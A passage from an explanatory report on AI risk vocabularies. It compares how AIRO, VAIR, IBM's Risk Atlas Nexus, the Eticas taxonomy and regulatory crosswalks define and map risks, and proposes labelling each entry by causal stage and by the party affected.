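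ISO's definition of risk was broader than AIRO needed, and the AI Act's would be awkward in an ontology. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which is a measurement, and it is hard to attach a cause and a consequence to a measurement. In AIRO, a risk has to be something that can have both, with likelihood and severity recorded alongside.

A drawback of AIRO is that it often uses "risk" for things others would call something else. ISO defines a consequence as the outcome of an event. Golpayegani and colleagues replaced "event" with "risk" for accuracy, so risk takes the event's place in the middle of the chain. The Proctify record, for example, lists "inaccuracy for darker skin" as a risk, but a product-safety engineer would call it a hazard.

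A company that uses AIRO to prepare documents for a regulator therefore has to convert its records to the Act's meaning of "risk" by giving each recorded risk a probability and a severity of harm. AIRO has places for both, but it also adds a third meaning of "risk" to the two that companies already had to reconcile.

Golpayegani and colleagues relied on ISO/IEC 23894 and related standards because they considered them strong candidates for official recognition under the AI Act. The European committee's own draft, prEN 18228, instead uses the product-safety terms hazard, hazardous situation and harm. AIRO's main risk concepts include only hazard, so it may need some additions if the draft becomes final. These seem manageable, because AIRO's concepts and relations changed very little when Golpayegani and colleagues updated it through seven versions of the Act between 2021 and 2024.

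### Mistakes that software won't catch

One advantage of an ontology is that software can check it for contradictions. Golpayegani and colleagues tested AIRO and VAIR with reasoners, programs that work out what follows from a set of statements and report any conflict. But a reasoner can only check for violations of rules that somebody has written down.

One such rule is that two classes are disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to both. If an ontology declares "person" and "document" disjoint, a reasoner will report an error when somebody enters the same item as both. An automated scan for common design faults flagged that AIRO and VAIR lack this rule for some classes. Golpayegani and colleagues left it out deliberately, because the same thing can belong to more than one class, so software will not always catch an item filed under two classes by mistake.

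This was probably the right decision, because the Uber driver is both a user and a subject of the system. A rule that no consequence can be a risk source would also make some real cases impossible to record, such as the hospital data breach that later led to fraud. The drawback of this flexibility is that correct use depends on people.

Golpayegani and colleagues also chose not to restrict what some relations can connect. "Has risk", for example, can start from any kind of thing. This makes AIRO easier to adapt to unusual cases, but it removes another way for software to detect a misplaced entry.

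Vulnerabilities are especially easy to misclassify. Lower accuracy for some faces could be a hazard, because it can lead to harm. It could also be a vulnerability, because it is a property of the system that makes errors more likely when, for example, a driver takes his picture in poor light. In AIRO, only hazards and threats are kinds of risk source, so if an analyst labels the problem a vulnerability, a search for risk sources will miss it.

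VAIR's narrower terms should reduce such differences by giving people ready-made labels, but they cover some parts of the chain much better than others. VAIR has 118 terms for the purposes of AI systems and 44 for risk sources, but only four for consequences and five for impacts. Companies describing how their systems could hurt people will often have to invent labels, and two companies may choose different names for the same harm. Golpayegani and colleagues included the terms they needed for tasks under the AI Act and did not intend VAIR to be exhaustive. They argued that a complete list would require agreement among many more people.

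A correct record can still mislead if it omits a source of risk. Golpayegani and colleagues' third case is VioGén, a system that Spanish police use to estimate how likely a victim of gender violence is to be assaulted again by the same person. The score helps determine whether she gets police protection. Officers could raise a score that seemed too low, which AIRO would treat as a risk control. But according to an audit cited in the paper, officers in most cases trusted the system's score despite warning signs. A record that listed the control without also listing the officers' over-reliance as a source of risk would make the system look safer than it was.

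### Has anyone tested whether people use the terms alike?

Golpayegani and colleagues used three cases, Proctify, Uber and VioGén, to show that AIRO works. They made up the first and chose the other two from AIAAIC's collection of incidents, partly because detailed documentation was available. The cases show that AIRO can describe quite different systems, but its designers modelled all three themselves, and people who design a vocabulary are the least likely to misunderstand it. Golpayegani and colleagues acknowledge that their set of examples was limited.

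They do not report a test in which independent people modelled the same case. Their other checks covered technical quality, such as whether the files follow good data-publishing practice and whether others can find and reuse them. AIRO and VAIR did very well on these, but users can still disagree about what a consequence is even when a vocabulary meets every technical requirement.

Golpayegani and colleagues found two outside studies that evaluated parts of their work. One evaluated VAIR in research on methods for ranking ontologies. The other asked AI practitioners and compliance experts about the five concepts for identifying high-risk systems, as part of a proposed template for impact assessments. The second study provides useful evidence about the legal part of the work, but it was not designed to test the terms for risk.

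A direct test of AIRO's definitions would take fairly little effort. Ten people who had no part in designing AIRO could read the same account of the Uber case and model it separately. The definitions would be clear enough for that case if most of them put the dismissal under "consequence". A split between "risk", "consequence" and "impact" would show the designers which definitions to rewrite. AIAAIC's harm taxonomy group revised its definitions after a similar exercise among its own members.

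### Who uses AIRO?

AIRO and VAIR are also part of a larger project, the Data Privacy Vocabulary. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, has maintained this vocabulary since 2019. It originally described how organisations handle personal data, mainly for the EU's data protection law. Golpayegani and colleagues noticed that it overlapped with AIRO and asked the group to consider covering AI too. In response, the group created new extensions for AI and the AI Act and expanded its existing ones for technology and risk.

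The arrangement lets a company whose AI system processes personal data describe its duties under both laws with one vocabulary. The group had to agree on each concept before including it, so people outside the original team gave AIRO's terms some scrutiny. Not all of this scrutiny was independent, because Harshvardhan Pandit, who co-wrote AIRO, is also a leading author of the Data Privacy Vocabulary. The group will continue to maintain the terms, whereas the EU-US glossary no longer has the council that produced it.

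To measure uptake, Golpayegani and colleagues examined studies that had cited their original papers by July 2026. Of these, 63 cited the AIRO paper and 58 cited the VAIR paper, with ten citing both.

| How the studies used the work | Citing AIRO (63) | Citing VAIR (58) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned it as related work | 36 | 23 |
| Cited it for background | 9 | 21 |
| Reused the ontology or vocabulary | 22 | 8 |
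| Reused the legal analysis | 3 | 14 |
| Evaluated it | 0 | 2 |

A study can appear in more than one row. About a third of the studies citing AIRO reused it, which is a respectable share for an academic ontology. These studies cover compliance checking, medical AI and the documentation of bias, and a research group at IBM is among the users. About one in seven of the studies citing VAIR reused its terms, while more borrowed the legal analysis in its paper. Researchers at Nokia Bell Labs, for example, have repeatedly used its five concepts for identifying high-risk systems.

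The figures could overstate or understate adoption. "Reuse" includes studies that only drew on AIRO's concepts as a reference, without loading the files into any software. The count excludes the first author's citations of her own work, but not her co-authors' self-citations. But it leaves out any company that uses AIRO internally and never publishes a paper.

AIRO's inclusion in the Data Privacy Vocabulary has led to little reuse so far. Golpayegani and colleagues found only two studies that reused AIRO through the vocabulary. One is the Eticas audit taxonomy, and the other, which Pandit co-wrote, is about assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights.

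## Can frameworks keep their own words and still be compared?

Frameworks can keep their own words and still be compared if somebody makes a mapping, which is a record of how the entries in one framework correspond to the entries in another. NIST can then keep using "confabulation" and IBM "hallucination", and a reader can look up that both mean a model's false statements. Mappings work well for finding related entries. They are less reliable when people treat linked entries as the same thing, because some links join a problem to its remedy, or a legal category to a measurement.

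### Five kinds of match

A useful mapping specifies how two entries correspond. W3C's *SKOS Reference*, a standard for machine-readable vocabularies, defines five types of match. The examples below come from IBM's mappings of AI risks.

| Match | Meaning | Example | Can it be chained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Almost certainly interchangeable across a wide range of searches | NIST's "confabulation" and IBM's "hallucination" | Yes |
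| Close | Similar enough to be interchangeable in some searches | IBM's "toxic output" and NIST's "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content" | No |
| Broad | The second entry is broader than the first | IBM's "evasion attack" and NIST's "information security" | No |
| Narrow | The second entry is narrower than the first | NIST's "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" and IBM's "harmful code generation" | No |
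| Related | Associated in some other way | IBM's "toxic output" and MLCommons' "violent crimes" | No |

Chaining means inferring a new match from two existing ones. If A is an exact match for B, and B for C, a program may conclude that A is an exact match for C. W3C doesn't allow this for close matches because small differences could add up to "compound errors". Even when an exact match is followed by a broad one, a program can't infer a new broad match.

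IBM's data show why the restriction on chaining close matches matters. IBM lists "toxic output" as a close match for two NIST entries, one on obscene and abusive content and one on dangerous, violent or hateful content. The first entry includes sexual images of adults made without their consent. The second is also a close match for MLCommons' "hate". Each link is reasonable, but a program that chained them would treat those images as a close match for hate speech.

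Choosing an exact match therefore affects more than the two entries. Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates* gives the example of a program that may merge two entries if they are an exact match but not if they are a close match. ADL's *Properties for relating terms between different vocabularies* warns that an exact match "makes a bold claim" and advises people to try very hard not to use it.

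SKOS has no match type for cause and effect. Biased training data and a lost job interview could only be linked as "related", the same label that would link two kinds of offensive language. A reader would learn that the entries are connected, but not which one leads to the other.

### What one row records

SKOS also has no place to record who made a match or how sure they were, as Mapping Commons points out. The Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM) adds these details. People usually store SSSOM mappings in a plain table with one match per row. The example in Mapping Commons' *SSSOM Official Data Model Documentation* is about food, while IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* has a sample row for AI risks.

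| Field | Food example | IBM's sample |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | Apple | Violent crimes |
| Match type | Exact | Related |
| Second entry | Apple (whole) | Harmful output |
| Justification | A person chose the match | A person chose the match |
| Author | A researcher's ID | An email address |
| Date | – | 31 March 2025 |
| Confidence | 0.95 | – |
| Comment | Considers an entry for sliced apples instead | "A sample mapping" |

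The comment may be the most useful field. In the apple row, it explains why another match was rejected, so a cook who needs sliced apples knows to look further. A similar comment on an AI risk could explain that one entry covers leaks in general and the other only leaks caused by attackers.

SSSOM also distinguishes matches that a person chose from those that a program inferred by chaining other matches. *Transparent provenance for derived semantic mappings in SSSOM* proposes a further field listing the matches that the program used. If one of those was wrong, the file's maintainer could find everything that depended on it.

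SSSOM allows relations other than the five SKOS types. A second sample row from IBM uses "see also", and a mapping could also use a new relation such as "can lead to". This relation would preserve the order of the causal chain, provided the people who made and used the mapping agreed on what it meant.

### IBM's atlas and over-reliance

IBM and Eticas have each built a large set of mappings between AI risk frameworks. Both companies sell AI governance services, so each would gain if customers adopted its list as the one that connects the others. But much of their work is open to inspection, and IBM's tool includes the Eticas taxonomy.

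IBM's AI Risk Atlas groups risks by whether they originate in a model's input, its inference, its output or outside the technology (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025, *AI Risk Atlas*). A companion tool, Risk Atlas Nexus, links these risks to entries in other frameworks. A compliance officer can describe a planned system, such as a medical chatbot, and a language model suggests which risks apply. She can then open a suggested risk, such as confabulation, to see related entries, possible controls and relevant benchmarks.

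The atlas's page on hallucination lists two "Related Risks", NIST's confabulation and OWASP's over-reliance, but gives no match type for either, although they relate to hallucination in different ways. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* lists hallucination as an exact match for confabulation, which is fair because both terms mean false statements by a model. Over-reliance is something people do, and the security specialist Chris Hughes, quoted by ReversingLabs, said it wasn't necessarily "a direct technical vulnerability" like some others on OWASP's list.

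IBM's example of hallucination also involves over-reliance. A lawyer used ChatGPT to research an injury claim, and it invented court cases. He asked whether they were real, it replied that they were, and he cited them without checking elsewhere. The court imposed sanctions. The invented cases were the event, the lawyer's trust in the chatbot was a vulnerability, and the sanctions were the harm. "Related" is the right SKOS match for hallucination and over-reliance because they can contribute to the same accident. An exact match would be wrong because a better model would hallucinate less but might make lawyers trust it more.

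The over-reliance link also shows how a mapping can go out of date. Bagehorn and colleagues' page refers to version 1.1 of OWASP's list, where entry LLM09 was over-reliance. According to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, in the 2025 edition LLM09 became misinformation, which is much closer to hallucination. Someone who updated the version number but kept "LLM09" would link hallucination to a different kind of entry.

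Nexus is more useful for finding entries than for counting them. In a run from November 2025, it held 556 "risks" from 11 taxonomies. They include an evasion attack, which is a threat, and damage to the environment, which is a harm. They also include categories from MIT's Causal Taxonomy, such as "AI", "Other" and "Post-deployment". These categories describe attributes of a risk, so 556 overstates the number of problems even if none of the entries are duplicates.

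*Risk Atlas Nexus* largely borrows its definition of risk from AIRO, which has separate terms for sources, consequences and impacts (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026). But the tool puts every imported entry in the same class, which loses those distinctions.

IBM's related matches also vary widely in strength. IBM classes its "impact on the environment" as only related to MIT's subdomain on environmental harm, although the two sound nearly identical. It gives the same label to the link between MLCommons' "violent crimes" and OWASP's "sensitive information disclosure". A chatbot that gives a stalker somebody's address could connect the two, but the record gives no reason for the match. The records in the quickstart list the matching entries without the authors, justifications or confidence scores that SSSOM allows for.

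People can write new mappings for Nexus by hand or let software propose them. The software either compares the meanings of entries numerically or uses a language model to assess whether they might be related. IBM calls human verification of the results "essential". That seems right, because both methods look for similarity, and a cause and its effect often have similar descriptions.

There is little evidence that the mappings help users. Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to the online demonstration and positive informal feedback. Neither shows whether a compliance officer finds more of the relevant risks with Nexus than with a single list.

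### A leak and the control that prevents it

Eticas's taxonomy distinguishes more carefully between kinds of entry. Galdon Clavell and colleagues separate a risk from its causes and from its mechanisms, which are the ways it surfaces. They use SKOS match types to map the taxonomy to 18 other frameworks, and illustrate the method with leaks of personally identifiable information, such as email addresses.

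Splitting "privacy" into separate entries for disclosure and memorisation lets an auditor set a different threshold for each. In disclosure, a model reveals personal data that somebody entered into a conversation. The DecodingTrust benchmark tested this on an early version of GPT-4, which revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three. In memorisation, the model repeats personal data from its training. Eticas gives memorisation its worst severity score from a rate of 30%, but disclosure only from 60%, because in a disclosure the user at least knew that the data were in the conversation.

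The mappings are less careful. Galdon Clavell and colleagues link PII leakage to entries in seven frameworks:

| Framework | Match | What the other entry is |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, a standard for AI systems | Exact | A control, "Prevent PII leakage" |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Exact | An event, the leaking of private information |
| AIR 2024, a list drawn from regulations and company policies | Exact | A clause on PII |
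| IBM's AI Risk Atlas | Exact | An event, personal information in a model's output |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Close | A topic, data privacy |
| W3C's Data Privacy Vocabulary | Close | An event, unauthorised disclosure of data |
| EU AI Act | Narrow | A legal provision on attacks against confidentiality |

The first match is wrong because a leak is an event, while preventing leaks is something an organization does. A hospital can have the control and still suffer a leak, or lack it and avoid one by luck.

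Galdon Clavell and colleagues make the same point about another entry. They reject an exact match between unequal outcomes for protected groups and an ISO control on impact assessments, because "a harm and an activity are not the same kind of thing". They record a close match instead, which still seems too strong. A related match would bring up the control in a search without implying that the control could replace the harm.

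The mistake spreads because exact matches can be chained. The Eticas entry has four exact matches, so a program can infer six more among those four entries. Three of these link the AIUC-1 control to the leaks described by MIT, AIR 2024 and IBM. A program that merged exact matches would put the leaks and the control in one record, and a company looking up which risks it still had to address might find "Prevent PII leakage" on the list.

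The AI Act match has a different fault. An attack on confidentiality is a possible cause of a PII leak, but a narrow match implies that it is a kind of PII leak. The attack may fail, or it may steal a company's secrets without revealing anyone's personal data.

The mappings also depend on the version of the taxonomy. Galdon Clavell and colleagues ran the PII example against version 2.0.0 of their taxonomy. In version 3.0.0, the entry has become "sensitive information leakage" and also covers confidential business data. The old identifier redirects to the new entry, so anyone who saved the exact match to AIR 2024's clause on PII would need to change it to a narrow match.

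Eticas handles missing matches better. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their taxonomy with the 12 risk areas in NIST's generative AI profile. The taxonomy covered seven directly, four partially and one, intellectual property, not at all. They recorded a gap instead of linking intellectual property to their entry on confidential data, on the principle of "named gaps over weak matches". A company with copyright problems then knows that it needs another framework.

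### Three verdicts on one system

Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, examines the common practice of setting clauses of the AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 side by side in tables. Dhiman thinks these tables are useful but warns that they can fail silently. The clauses in a row can appear to cover the same subject even though one text regulates an AI system, another describes a process for managing risk and the third covers an organisation's management.

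A crosswalk may record little about how two documents relate. One on NIST's website (NIST, 2025) lists the functions of NIST's framework beside clauses of ISO/IEC 23894, without a match type. Clause 5.4, on design, appears beside both "Govern" and "Map". A reader can see where to look in each document, but not whether work done under one would satisfy the other. NIST requires any crosswalk listed on its *Crosswalk Documents* page to reflect its framework accurately, and its staff check submissions against this and the page's other conditions.

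In Dhiman's most serious example, a company treats its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that a particular hiring tool complies with the AI Act. The certificate shows only that the company's management system meets the standard, so the company has confused two kinds of evidence and may be legally liable. Galdon Clavell and colleagues risk encouraging a similar confusion when they write that one mapped risk "discharges evidence against all seven regimes at the conceptual level". A leak test may be relevant to all seven frameworks, but passing it doesn't necessarily satisfy any of them.

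Applying the three texts can also lead to different verdicts on risk. In one of Dhiman's cases, a system decides which medical scans a radiologist should look at first. The system is high-risk under the AI Act because of its intended purpose. An assessment under NIST's framework might find that little risk remains, perhaps because the radiologist still examines every scan. The hospital's own assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 could produce a third result. Dhiman wants organisations to record all three verdicts rather than average them.

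Suppose the hospital scores high risk as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1. If the verdict under the Act is high and the other two are low, the average is 1.67, which rounds to medium, a rating that matches none of the three verdicts. It understates the hospital's legal position while exaggerating the risk its assessors found.

The advice to keep the verdicts separate is sound, but there should arguably be four, because a system's legal category under the Act can differ from the risk its provider must estimate under Article 9.

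Dhiman's scheme has some of the weaknesses he criticises. He sorts the contents of the three texts into eight domains. One domain puts Article 9 beside NIST's "Map" and "Measure" functions and ISO's clause on risk assessment, but he doesn't give the types of match between them. In the medical example, one document serves all three texts. This would save work, but only if its author keeps harm to patients separate from harm to the hospital's objectives. Dhiman acknowledges that his scheme is conceptual and that nobody has yet validated it in long-term field studies or controlled experiments.

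### One definition or several?

The Society for Risk Analysis, whose first committee failed to agree on a definition of risk, now publishes a glossary that includes several. The glossary separates definitions of risk from ways to measure it. It lists "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" as a definition and a combination of probability and severity as a measure. MIT's repository uses the first and the AI Act uses the second, so on this view they need not contradict each other.

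Allowing several definitions makes sense because people use them for different purposes. A company board needs to consider opportunities as well as losses, which ISO's definition allows and a product-safety definition does not. Galdon Clavell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole frameworks, arguing that researchers benefit from comprehensive catalogues, developers from lists sorted by stage of development, policymakers from principles, and auditors from lists of things they can test. They conclude that the field needs multiple frameworks. This is reasonable, though it also suits their company's interests, since the company offers to connect those frameworks.

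This approach relies on authors to state which definition they are using, but most of the documents in MIT's repository don't specify one. Readers can't tell from a glossary with several definitions which one the author meant.

A single definition is also fairer when a text imposes duties. If each company could choose what "risk" meant, the maker of the biased hiring tool could define it as the effect on its own profits. People who combine data also need a shared definition, because they can't add hazards counted under Guide 51 to those counted under the OECD's definition.

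Mapping still requires some shared vocabulary. Linking each of 74 frameworks directly to every other would take 2,701 sets of mappings (74 × 73 ÷ 2), while linking each to a common hub would take only 74, which makes IBM's and Eticas's projects attractive. But under SKOS, a program can use the hub to infer that terms from two frameworks are equivalent only if both terms' links to the hub are exact. Eticas's entry on unequal outcomes for protected groups has ten matches in eight frameworks, and none is exact. A reader can use the entry to find the relevant passages, but a program can't infer from it that any two of them mean the same thing.

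It is probably best for each law or dataset to use one definition of each term, and for the field to keep several. Authors would still need to state which definition they were using, and anyone linking two frameworks would need to know what kind of thing each entry described.

### Two labels for every entry

Authors could label each entry with its stage (source, event or harm) and the party affected, which would be a much smaller change than adopting a common vocabulary. They could keep their own names, categories and definitions of risk. Vulnerabilities would count as sources, and anything that isn't a stage in a causal chain, such as a control or a legal duty, would get no stage label.

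The hospital data breach is a hard test, because it was a harm to the patient whose employer could read her diagnosis but a hazard to the one in whose name a fraudster later borrowed money. Suppose the fraudster borrowed €5,000 and the hospital also has to pay a fine. A list with the single entry "data breach" could mean any part of this. With labels, it might contain:

| Entry | Stage | Party affected |
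|---|---|---|
| Intruder copies patients' records | Event | Patients and hospital |
| Employer learns a patient's diagnosis | Harm | First patient |
| Fraudster holds a patient's details | Source | Second patient |
| Patient owes money he did not borrow | Harm | Second patient |
| Hospital pays a fine | Harm | Hospital |

Labels that show whether an entry is an event or a harm, and whom it affects, remove the main ambiguity. If one framework lists "data breach" as an event affecting a hospital and another lists it as a harm to patients, a reader can see that the entries don't match exactly. The labels also help a regulator concerned with patients to set aside entries such as a fine on the hospital, and help the hospital's finance director to find them immediately.

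The labels would also allow a simple check on mappings, which would reject any exact match between entries with different stages or affected parties. "Confabulation" and "hallucination" would pass because both are events that affect users. Hallucination and over-reliance would fail because hallucination is an event and over-reliance is a source. PII leakage and "Prevent PII leakage" would fail because the second is a control, and controls have no stage. Software could apply this rule to thousands of rows, but a person would still have to assign the labels and review the matches that passed.

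People would sometimes disagree on the labels, since Guide 51 and STPA treat a leaked diagnosis differently. A framework would need to state its rule, for example that loss of privacy is a harm in itself. The labels can also change over time. The second patient's stolen details are a source of harm for as long as a fraudster might use them, and nobody can know at the time of the breach whether one will.

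Two labels can't prevent all double counting either. If the bank cancels the second patient's debt, it bears the €5,000 loss instead of him. A list could then contain "fraudulent debt", a harm to the patient, and "loan losses", a harm to the bank. Both labels would be correct, but adding the entries would give €10,000. To avoid this, the list would also need a link showing that the loss had moved from the patient to the bank. AIRO can store this kind of information.

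At one minute per entry, one person could label all 1,725 entries in MIT's repository in only about 29 hours. If a second person did the same, their disagreements would show which descriptions were too vague to map.
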